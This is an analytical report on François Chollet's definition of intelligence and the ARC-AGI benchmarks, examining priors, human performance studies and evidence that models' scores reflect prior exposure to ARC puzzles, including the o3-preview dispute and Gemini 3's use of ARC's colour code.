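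The same choice arises for people, whose starting point could be the genome, the newborn or the adult taking the test. Years of handling objects and going to school count as experience if the starting point is the genome or the newborn, but as priors if it is the adult. Chollet thinks the genome contributes little knowledge that is special to humans, since evolution passes on information very slowly and only about things that stay the same for a long time. This may be right, but a small amount of information can be highly relevant. An innate tendency to see touching cells as one object, for example, might help a great deal on grid puzzles. A fair comparison would at least use matching starting points, and not count all of a model's training data as experience while counting only the test session for an adult.

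Knowledge of how to learn is also difficult to count. People seem to expect causes to have effects and complicated things to consist of simpler parts, and these expectations help them learn almost anything. Chollet argues that a test shouldn't control for these assumptions, because they are the intelligence it is trying to measure. But in his formula, P covers everything in the starting system that shortens the solution, including the learning method.

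A pretrained model might learn from computer code to propose a rule, test it and drop it when it fails. By Chollet's argument, the model should get credit for that. It might also learn from grid puzzles which rules puzzle designers like, which should count against it. A single training run can teach both, and it is hard to see how anyone would separate their effects.

### What the developers knew

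Some of a system's success may also be due to the people who built it. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization and illustrates each with an example of sorting images.

- System-centric generalization is success in situations that the system itself hasn't met. An engineer trains a classifier on some images and tests it on others. The result ignores any knowledge that she built into the classifier.
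- Developer-aware generalization is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. An engineer studies some images herself and writes fixed rules for sorting them. Her program has learned nothing, but it can still generalize in this sense if it works on images that she hadn't seen either.

The two are equivalent if the developer is treated as part of the system. Their formulas differ only in the term Start. The version of GD above includes it, which makes that version developer-aware. Without Start, system B's difficulty rises from 0.1 to 0.9, because the 80 bits its developers gave it are counted as information it had to work out.

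A model that is trained on computer-generated puzzles and then solves a hidden one has generalized in the system-centric sense. It has also generalized in the developer-aware sense only if the person who wrote the generator had not already thought of that kind of puzzle. Developers who never see the private puzzles may still have had the same ideas as the puzzle designers.

Chollet believes that people generalize in both senses. They adapt quickly to situations new to them, and they cope with situations that no human had met while the species was evolving. Evolution takes the developer's place in this comparison.

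### Does the definition penalise knowledge?

The formula counts an experienced doctor's thirty years of practice against her, though many people would call her more intelligent for being able to use it on an unfamiliar case. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that definitions of this type have unacceptable consequences. Human intelligence would decline with age, since many studies find that children learn better than adults. AI systems would be far more intelligent than people, since they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. Chen also worries that researchers who adopt the definition will neglect systems that do useful things well.

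The point about memorising doesn't work against Chollet's formula, which gives no credit for a task with a generalization difficulty of zero, however quickly the system learns it. The point about children is stronger. An adult who knows more about a task than a child has higher priors and less left to work out, so she gets a lower result unless she makes up for it by needing less experience. One can accept this and say that the formula measures something narrower than what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when somebody simply wants a task done.

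Chen also objects that learning curves can cross. One student learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly and is faster near the end. Chollet avoids this problem by comparing systems at a fixed level of skill, but then the ranking depends on which level is chosen. The first student may rank as more intelligent at 80% and the second at 99%.

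Every learner has to assume something about the world, so relying on priors isn't cheating either. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method does better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet calls people's innate assumptions the source of their ability to learn quickly. Pfister and Jud add that a method with more built-in assumptions works more efficiently where they hold and worse where they don't. On this view, intelligence needs a moderate amount of prior knowledge, yet every relevant bit of it lowers the result of the formula.

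Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that a notion as sprawling as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

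### Who chooses the tasks?

The formula averages over a range of tasks, so somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how valuable each one is. If grid puzzles and conversation count equally, a system with a ratio of 1.5 on grid puzzles and 0.1 on conversation averages 0.8, which beats a system with 0.5 on both. If conversation counts nine times as much as grid puzzles, the first system averages 0.24 and falls behind the second.

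Chollet acknowledges this. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that we can currently assess only the range of tasks that matter to people. Pfister and Jud disagree. They argue that a tester can set any goal in any simulated world, even one with four dimensions or different laws of physics, as long as the tester can measure how well the system achieves it. Testing only on tasks that matter to people might also tempt developers to build in human assumptions, which could handicap a system in studying bacteria or deep space.

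Their proposal would make it harder to prepare for a test, but someone would still have to choose which worlds to generate and how often. Both sides want a much wider range of tasks than coloured grids, so even an exact result for ARC-AGI's puzzles would cover only a small part of that range.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate H(s) for every string s. Finding a program that outputs s shows that H(s) is at most that program's length, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H(s).

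Gurevich also objects that generalization difficulty depends on the choice of programming language. The length of the shortest program varies between languages, but theorists usually ignore this because changing the language changes every length by at most a constant. Generalization difficulty, however, is a ratio of two lengths, and adding a constant to both can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every length is a million bits greater, they are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1.

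That language is contrived, but a much smaller constant still matters when solutions are short. In the toy case, if every program had to begin with the same 100 bits of boilerplate, system A's ratio would rise from 1.5 to 4 and system B's from 0.11 to 1.2. A's lead would shrink from a factor of more than 13 to about three. One could agree on a simple language with as little built in as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle, though it leaves the first problem unsolved. He concludes that the approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics, which can serve as inspiration.

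Some researchers have tried to replace the uncomputable terms with things they can measure. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, had language models write small programs from instructions in English, such as searching the web and saving the results to a file. They measured difficulty by how far the correct program was from the nearest one in the training set, and experience by computing power multiplied by training time. A version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters got the highest score, 7,903. One with 1.5 billion parameters wrote slightly better programs but scored only 6,390, because it used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computing.

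The ranking does reward efficiency, but the test tasks were very close to the training tasks, and computing is a poor proxy for relevant information. Most importantly, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues gave every model the same constant for priors, although the models had been pretrained on different data. They admit that it isn't clear how to measure such differences. They suggest, for example, comparing a system's results with and without a particular piece of prior knowledge. For a large commercial model, this could mean retraining it without any grid puzzles, which only its developer could do.

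*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the difficulty of the task. It estimates what fraction of the rules that fit the training data also work on new data. If one in 1,024 does, the learner needs another 10 bits of information, beyond the training data, to pick it out. By this measure, recognising photographs requires more built-in knowledge than recognising handwritten digits, as one would expect. Learning to classify simple images from a few examples requires more of it than learning to classify complex images from a large training set, and a grid puzzle with three example pairs resembles the first case. The estimates depend on strong simplifying assumptions, and Boopathy and colleagues offer them as a guide to general trends.

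Chollet says measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, at the same level of skill, and calling the one that needed less experience more intelligent. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 partly follow this advice by giving every solver the same few example pairs and assuming no knowledge beyond Core Knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 also compares how many moves people and machines need, as a practical stand-in for experience.

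But these rules apply only after the test begins. Pfister and Jud complain that the ARC-AGI-1 contest limited how much computing a program could use on the puzzles but did not account for its earlier training. Some entrants in 2024 had trained their systems on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, and they faced the same limits as entrants who had not.

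## Do people really solve the puzzles without prior exposure?

Nobody limited what the contest systems could learn before the test, and nobody can limit what people learn before it either. When ARC Prize says that people solve its tasks without prior training, it could mean that they haven't seen the test puzzles, which is very likely true; that they haven't practised this kind of puzzle, which is roughly true, though less so in some studies than in others; or that nothing they have learned helps them, which isn't true. The real disagreement is about how much what people have already learned helps them, and how it compares with a model's training.

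### How well do people do on the grid puzzles?

The early evidence came from very few people. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and each solved the puzzles the other missed. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not what most people would score.

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), a New York University study, then tested a broader group of 95 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each person did an easy tutorial puzzle and then 10 puzzles from a set of 40, with three tries at each. The average success rate was 83.8%. But all 40 puzzles came from the training set, and the researchers excluded puzzles with large output grids.

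*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers. Most of them got five puzzles, again with three tries at each. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. If only their first two tries count, as in ARC Prize's usual scoring, the evaluation figure falls to 60.2%.

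Results varied widely between people. Of those given evaluation puzzles, about a third solved every one they tried and about a sixth solved none. A quarter of these participants left before the end. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 55.9% if those who left had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They warn that the average describes what a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay, and that better pay or a different group could change it.

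For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own in-person tests with 407 volunteers from a wide range of occupations (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The volunteers worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, many of which belonged to puzzles that the foundation later dropped. On the puzzles it kept, they solved 66% of the test grids, or 75% if each puzzle counts equally however many people tried it. These figures may slightly understate the volunteers' ability, because looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

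The best models now beat all these averages. Claude Opus 5's 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 matches the two early solvers' scores, and its 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 is well above the volunteers' average. The comparison is rough because the people and the model didn't attempt exactly the same puzzles. Still, the grid puzzles no longer fit the description "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

The puzzles may never have been quite as easy for people as the slogan suggests. The foundation's technical paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives an average time of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. But LeGris and colleagues found that people took more than four minutes per try on the training puzzles, although they spent much of that time drawing the answer.

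### What does "humans solve 100%" mean?

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, so a task that eight out of ten failed would still count as solved.

The ARC-AGI-3 games follow the same rule. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486, who tried 414 candidate games between them. The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco without mentioning AI testing. It paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person could attempt a game only once but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Typically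 about ten people tried each game.

At least two people finished every game that the foundation kept, but most attempts failed. The foundation's published results cover the 25 public games, where players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The technical paper describes the private games, which count toward the official score, as significantly more difficult, so their average may be even lower.

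Many of those who failed completed most of the levels. In the game that two of 14 players finished, another four completed eight of the nine levels. Some of them may have run out of time or moved on to a game where the five-dollar reward looked easier to earn. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, but milder cases could remain in the data.

| Study | Tasks | Average success | Tasks solved by the group |
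|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles | 84% | 100%, by at least one person |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles | 76% | 99%, by at least one person |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles | 64% | 99%, by at least one person |
| Chollet and colleagues | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, final selection | 66% of test grids, or 75% averaged by puzzle | 100%, by at least two people |
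| ARC Prize Foundation | 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games | 42% of plays | 100%, by at least two people |

For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the 100% is a condition the foundation imposed when it chose the tasks. It dropped puzzles that too few people solved and sent games back to their developers for revision if fewer than two people finished them.

The rule is lenient. Suppose ten people try a game and each independently has the same chance p of finishing it. The chance that at least two finish is 1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9, which is 99% if p is 50% and still 62% if p is only 20%. A game that misses the target can also be revised and tried again, so a game that four in five people can't finish has a good chance of being included.

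The rule makes sense if the aim is to show that people can solve a task. LeGris and colleagues call this ability competence and distinguish it from performance, which is how well people typically do. Two independent successes by ordinary members of the public are good evidence of competence. But comparing the panel's 100% with one model's score would be misleading, because the panel gets full credit for a task if any two of its members solve it. One could instead compare a single model with a single person, or a panel of different models with a panel of people.

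### Have people practised this kind of puzzle?

None of these participants is likely to have practiced nearly as much as a model might, on thousands of grid puzzles with their answers. But the studies did give people some practice. Johnson and colleagues used a tutorial, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which tested people on a related set of grid puzzles, gave them two very simple warm-up puzzles with unlimited tries. It also used "attention checks" to exclude people who weren't trying, which makes sense but probably raises the human average.

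People also practised during the sessions. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers made 13,405 attempts at test grids over 515 sessions, or about 26 per session. Since there were only 407 volunteers, some must have attended more than one session. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, people played about nine games per session on average. Each game was new to them, but by the ninth they would have known that the first level is easy and that later levels build on earlier ones.

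This practice may have made little difference. One could test this by checking whether people did better on the tasks they happened to get late in a session. Even if they did, learning a format from a handful of tasks is just what Chollet means by intelligence, so it would be odd to hold it against them. Such learning only means that "first contact" describes each game better than it describes the whole session.

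Practice before the study is harder to assess. Chollet and colleagues asked the ARC-AGI-2 volunteers about their occupation, their experience with technology, programming and mathematics, and how good they were at puzzles. None of the answers had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge.

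That result is some evidence against the idea that people succeed because they have done similar puzzles before. If a background in programming or puzzles helped a great deal, the effect should have shown up among 407 people. But people often rate their own abilities inaccurately, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The survey also couldn't reveal the effect of anything nearly all the volunteers had in common, such as years of schooling and familiarity with screens.

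Research on older intelligence tests gives some reason to expect such effects. The older tests most similar to ARC are matrix tests, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. People tend to score somewhat higher when they retake such a test. Average scores also rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes can't have changed that much in two or three generations, so something in people's lives must have raised the scores. Possible causes include longer schooling, better nutrition and greater familiarity with abstract pictures, but researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

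Extra schooling also seems to raise scores on intelligence tests more generally. All this probably affects ARC scores to some extent, though the effects may not be equally large. Matrix tests are multiple-choice and use a limited set of rules, so a trick that helps with one item may help with many others, whereas each ARC puzzle has its own rule. The foundation's own tests provide little evidence about the effects of schooling or culture, because it held most of the ARC-AGI-2 sessions in San Diego and tested the games in San Francisco. A similar study of adults with little schooling would be much more informative.

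### What do children manage?

If people needed only innate knowledge to solve ARC puzzles, we might expect quite young children to solve simple ones. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues tested visitors aged 3 to 76 at a science museum in Amsterdam for *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (2024). Ordinary ARC puzzles are too hard for children, so the researchers made eight simple ones with three-by-three grids. Each had a single example pair, and people had one try.

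Children aged 3 to 5 got 17.2% of these puzzles right, compared with 49.8% at ages 6 to 8, 73.9% at ages 9 to 11, and 80.4% from age 12 upwards. On a harder set with five-by-five grids, the 9-to-11-year-olds scored 74.0% and the older group only 64.8%. The samples were fairly small (144 people for the simple set and 88 for the harder one, after exclusions). Parents sometimes helped their children, although the researchers had asked them not to, so the youngest children may have done even worse on their own.

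The youngest children's most common mistake was to copy one of the grids in front of them. Older children and adults more often had the right idea but made a slip in applying it, such as using the wrong colour.

The steep rise with age shows that people aren't born able to solve even very simple puzzles of this type. Comparing age groups can't show why they improve, because older children have both more experience and more mature brains, and can concentrate for longer and hold more in mind. But Opiełka and colleagues also cite earlier research on visual analogies, puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". Children usually begin to solve these between the ages of six and eight, but can do so earlier with training, so experience plays at least some part.

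Young children's low scores cast some doubt on the idea that ARC puzzles need only what people have at birth or acquire very early. A defender could reply that young children have the knowledge but can't yet reason well enough to use it, so they should be expected to score low on a test of reasoning.

### Do adults use more than Core Knowledge?

Johnson and colleagues asked people to write down the rule they had used for each puzzle. Most of the words were about things such as colours, shapes and positions, which fits Core Knowledge reasonably well. But some people wrote about a "tail", a "flower" or a "vessel", or compared what they saw to the video game Tetris. Puzzles that took more words to describe tended to be harder.

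Johnson and colleagues take this to suggest that some of people's speed and flexibility comes from concepts they already have, and that people may use language to think of possible rules. If so, adults draw on more than Chollet's list, even when a puzzle doesn't strictly require it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the unusual words were rare and people wrote the descriptions for others after submitting an answer. The word "Tetris" may have helped them explain a rule they had found in some other way.

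An experiment with a video game gives more direct evidence of how much people rely on prior knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers made versions that looked different but kept the same layout, rules and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

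| What the version hid | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object was (all were plain blocks) | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces one could stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with no two surfaces looking alike | 7.6 minutes |
| What each object was, and where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these | 20 minutes |

In the version that hid everything, players died about 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise pay to persuade people to continue. Some said they could only get through the game by memorising it.

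Visual complexity probably doesn't explain most of the difficulty people had with the altered games. Dubey and colleagues tested this by running a learning program with no knowledge of the world on similar versions of a smaller game. The program did about as well when they hid what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were climbable. Only the version in which similar things no longer looked alike slowed it down.

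These results support part of Chollet's design. Hiding what a key or a ladder looks like roughly doubled people's time, but hiding which things were objects hurt their performance more. Knowing which things are objects is much closer to Core Knowledge, and infants show signs of it within months. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 allow this knowledge but ban letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so they exclude the kind of knowledge that mattered less in this experiment.

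The results also show that it is misleading to describe people as starting from nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation writes that people and AI systems received identical information about the games and that "neither had an informational advantage". That may be true of the instructions, but the players also brought their knowledge of objects and a good deal of knowledge about games. Dubey and colleagues' players took about three minutes instead of 1.8 minutes when the arrow keys worked backwards, so even a minor habit like pressing left to go left saves time.

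This experiment doesn't show how much such knowledge helps with grid puzzles. One could run a similar experiment on puzzles whose grids are all the same size by rearranging the cells of every grid in the same way. Each puzzle would contain the same information as before, and a program that knew the new order could undo the shuffle. People would see only scattered dots, and I would be surprised if many of them found the rules.

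### Are evolution and childhood a kind of pretraining?

All this suggests an objection to the usual comparison of humans with models. If pretraining counts against a language model, it seems that evolution and childhood should count against a person. An adult who sits down with a puzzle has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and has spent decades looking at things and handling them.

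Chollet replies that he thinks evolution passes on too little information to give people much uniquely human innate knowledge. He adds that Core Knowledge is ancient and that humans share most of it with other species, particularly other primates.

The size of the genome supports him. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possible kinds, so each carries at most two bits. The total is at most about 750 megabytes for the whole body, not just the brain. A model's training data can be thousands of times larger. The genome couldn't hold a large stock of puzzle solutions, and there was never any evolutionary pressure to put one there.

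But even a little innate knowledge can be highly relevant to the puzzles. If other primates share most of our Core Knowledge and still couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2, as seems safe to assume, then people must also have something else. It could be a better ability to learn, which is what Chollet wants to measure, or language, schooling and other things people learn from each other, or a mixture of these.

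Chollet's reply also doesn't account for what people learn while growing up. He writes that people acquire the large majority of their skills and knowledge during their lifetimes. The limit on what a genome can hold doesn't apply to what someone learns from twenty years of seeing, talking and going to school. He tries to deal with this by designing tasks that don't require acquired knowledge, but such knowledge could still make them much easier.

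Childhood is similar to pretraining in that it gives people general experience that happens to be useful for grid puzzles, such as seeing things move behind other things, and a model's training may include this sort of experience too. But a model may also have had targeted practice on grid puzzles, and people have no equivalent of that.

People also have an advantage because other people made the puzzles. The designers chose rules that seemed natural to them, and the foundation then discarded tasks that too few members of the public could solve. The remaining tasks suit human ways of thinking. Models can learn some of these ways of thinking from human writing, but nobody selected the tasks to suit models.

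Assumptions can hurt a player when the game's designer doesn't share them. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space around her. All 30 human players assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

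## What had the models seen before they were tested?

A model can come to a test with four kinds of prior exposure, and the rules of ARC-AGI treat them differently.

- Test puzzles: a model that has trained on a puzzle and its answer may need no reasoning to solve it. The private set guards against this, and the semi-private set does so less securely.
- Public training puzzles: anyone may train a system on these, and ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose.
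- Machine-made puzzles: software can produce new puzzles of the same kind in any quantity. Contest entrants may train on them, and the winners of the 2025 contest did. For the games, the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls training on lookalikes "domain-specific overfitting". The foundation tries to keep systems prepared in this way off its official leaderboard, though it can't inspect a company's training data.
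- General knowledge: a model learns about symmetry, counting and computer programs from ordinary text and code. No rule forbids this, and it's hard to see how one could.

The foundation writes in the same paper that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1. That is hard to reconcile with the studies of people, or with its own later statement that today's reasoning models need extensive knowledge of a domain before they can adapt to new tasks in it. General knowledge can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identifying mirroring in an unfamiliar game but repeatedly comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

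A model's score would be nearly worthless as evidence if the test puzzles had leaked into its training data. General knowledge is less of a concern, because people bring similar knowledge to the test. Most of the argument is about training on practice puzzles, whether public or machine-made.

### The dispute over o3

The best-known argument began with o3-preview in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the model's scores on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at two levels of compute.

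| Puzzles | 6 chains of working per puzzle | 1,024 chains per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public evaluation | 82.8% | 91.5% |

According to the same post, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had contributed to the score.

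Some critics said that this invalidated the result, because OpenAI had prepared the model for a test of how it handles the unfamiliar. They also objected to comparing o3-preview with general-purpose models that they assumed had not been prepared in this way. Some suspected that a version without this preparation would have done much worse, reasoning that OpenAI would otherwise have published its score.

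Chollet answered that this is what the public training set is for. Other defenders pointed out that contest entrants had trained far more heavily on ARC puzzles without anyone complaining. They added that each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so 300 solved examples would mainly teach a model the format and style. An OpenAI employee said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no extra training on them at the end.

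OpenAI followed the rules, so the accusation of cheating is wrong. But practice can make a score weaker evidence of generality than it looks, and how much weaker depends on the kind of practice. Reading each puzzle once during pretraining would probably help little, since GPT-4o had presumably read many of the same puzzles and scored 5%. But in reinforcement learning, a model could attempt each puzzle thousands of times. OpenAI didn't say which kind of practice its model had.

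The lack of test results for a version not trained on the puzzles seems to be a weaker reason for suspicion. If OpenAI mixed the puzzles into its general training data, it may not have had such a version to test, and making one could have meant repeating much of the training.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a different model under the name o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, though some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a usable score.

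The 53% is about 23 points below o3-preview's lower score. The missing practice isn't the only possible cause of the gap, because OpenAI also gave the released model less computing power, added image input and adjusted it for chat. The released model still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, direct training on the public puzzles can't explain most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3.

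### Do models do better on public puzzles?

A higher score on public puzzles than on hidden ones is one of the few signs of exposure that outsiders can measure. o3-preview scored about 7 points higher on the public set than on the semi-private set when it used less computing, and 4 points higher when it used more. The semi-private set had only 100 puzzles, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

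Poetiq, a company that builds puzzle-solving software around other companies' models, noticed that many of those models also do significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports this and names contamination as the likely cause.

The hidden puzzles could also be harder. ARC Prize tried to rule this out for ARC-AGI-2 by making the sets similarly difficult for people, so that a score on one would predict a score on another. A gap between scores on public and hidden puzzles is therefore better evidence of contamination on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Poetiq said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it couldn't say whether the companies whose models the system uses had trained on them.

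### How a lab could mass-produce practice

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way for a lab to produce practice puzzles in bulk and train on them:

1. Developers ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. They repeat the process with the improved model.

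Step 3 requires answers to puzzles that a model has just invented, and nobody has written those answers down. One solution is to have the model write each puzzle's rule as a short program, then run the program on the input grids to produce the correct outputs.

The foundation says this process can scale to millions of puzzles. At some point the practice puzzles cover the likely rules so densely that almost any hidden puzzle resembles one the model has worked through. The model then has little or nothing to work out during the test.

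How thoroughly practice puzzles can cover the possible rules depends heavily on how complicated the rules are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every rule is a sequence of steps and that there are 50 possible steps. A million practice puzzles could then cover each of the 125,000 three-step rules eight times, but at most 16% of the 6.25 million four-step rules.

ARC Prize believes that heavy exposure of this general kind has affected results on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When it first made the claim, in December 2025, it said it couldn't tell whether the exposure was happening "incidentally or intentionally" and wasn't sure how much it helped. ARC Prize had some reason to stress the weaknesses of the old versions, because it was about to launch a new one, but it also had good reason to defend them, because it had presented them for years as resistant to memorisation.

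Experiments on smaller systems suggest how much machine-made puzzles can help. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes a small network, trained from scratch on grid puzzles, that solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles within two tries. The figure rose to 72.5% when the developers added data from Re-ARC, a program that generates new example grids for the rules of the public training puzzles. It reached about 81% with more of this data and a different way of storing information about each puzzle. Because Re-ARC only adds examples of the training puzzles' rules, the network must have learned something from them that also helped with the rules in the evaluation set.

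*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) found that further training on machine-made puzzles had no clear benefit on harder puzzles. Language models given this training solved between one and three of 18 test grids from ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, while the original model solved two. With so few grids, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

These systems are far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may need less practice to benefit from it, or may already have gained most of that benefit.

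### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The foundation's most concrete evidence of exposure comes from its tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation sent grids to the model as rows of digits, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or say which colour each digit stood for. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those digits.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because ARC's numbering isn't a general convention. In the standard codes for coloured text on a computer terminal, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had evidently learned ARC's colour code and used it when given only the digits. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data are well represented in the model, which seems right.

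The kind of training data is much less clear. Google could have trained the model on millions of machine-made puzzles, or the model could have learned the code from web pages about ARC. It could have learned the code even if no semi-private puzzle leaked.

We also can't tell from the remark how many points the exposure added. Someone who has read about ARC may know that 3 means green and still have to find each puzzle's rule. To measure the effect, testers would have to remove the familiar code and see how much the score falls.

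### What happens when the symbols change?

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) noticed that models sometimes based their rules on the numbers that stand for colours, for instance by picking out the colour with the highest number, although the numbering is arbitrary. So they replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "@" for 3, and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. They ran each version of the public evaluation sets twice.

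| Puzzles | Score with digits | Score with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On average, the model lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues think this suggests that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted models like GPT-5.2 to the usual digits, so their standard scores overestimate how well they would do without that familiarity. They call the experiment preliminary, and it involved only one model.

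The fall is large, but having seen ARC puzzles in training may not be the cause. Training data contains far more tables of numbers than grids of punctuation marks. Some of the symbols also have special meanings in computer code, and a model may split a row of symbols into fragments less evenly than a row of digits, which makes the cells harder to line up.

The form of a puzzle can greatly affect a model's score for reasons unrelated to ARC practice. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 puzzles in the usual text format but 23 when the researchers gave it a description of the objects in each grid. If familiarity with the usual format were all that mattered, the score should have fallen.

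A better experiment would keep the digits but shuffle them, so that throughout a puzzle 3 becomes 7, 7 becomes 0, and so on. The model would still be reading ordinary numbers, and only associations specific to ARC would be lost. But an unchanged score wouldn't rule out heavy training on similar puzzles, because developers who make training puzzles often shuffle the colours too.

With unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one try, roughly the average for paid online workers given three tries in LeGris and colleagues' study. Knowing the digits can't explain this score. But the puzzles are public, and changing the symbols doesn't change their rules, so a model that had practised on the same rules could still have benefited.

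### Could exposure explain everything?

Stored knowledge of the puzzles does not seem to be enough for a model to do well on them. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, yet GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4 close to 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, even the latest base models (here, language models that answer without test-time reasoning) still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

Deliberate training didn't help such models much either. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), language models trained further on ARC puzzles improved but still solved fewer than 10%.

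This is good evidence that reading about the puzzles isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against the mass-production loop, because when a reasoning model does better than a base model, either of two differences could be responsible. The reasoning model can think at length during the test, and it has been through reinforcement learning, when it would most likely have practiced heavily on grid puzzles if it did so at all.

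The two o3-preview scores avoid this problem because both came from the same model with the same training. With 172 times as much computing during the test, its semi-private score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, so the extra computing let it solve puzzles it otherwise got wrong.

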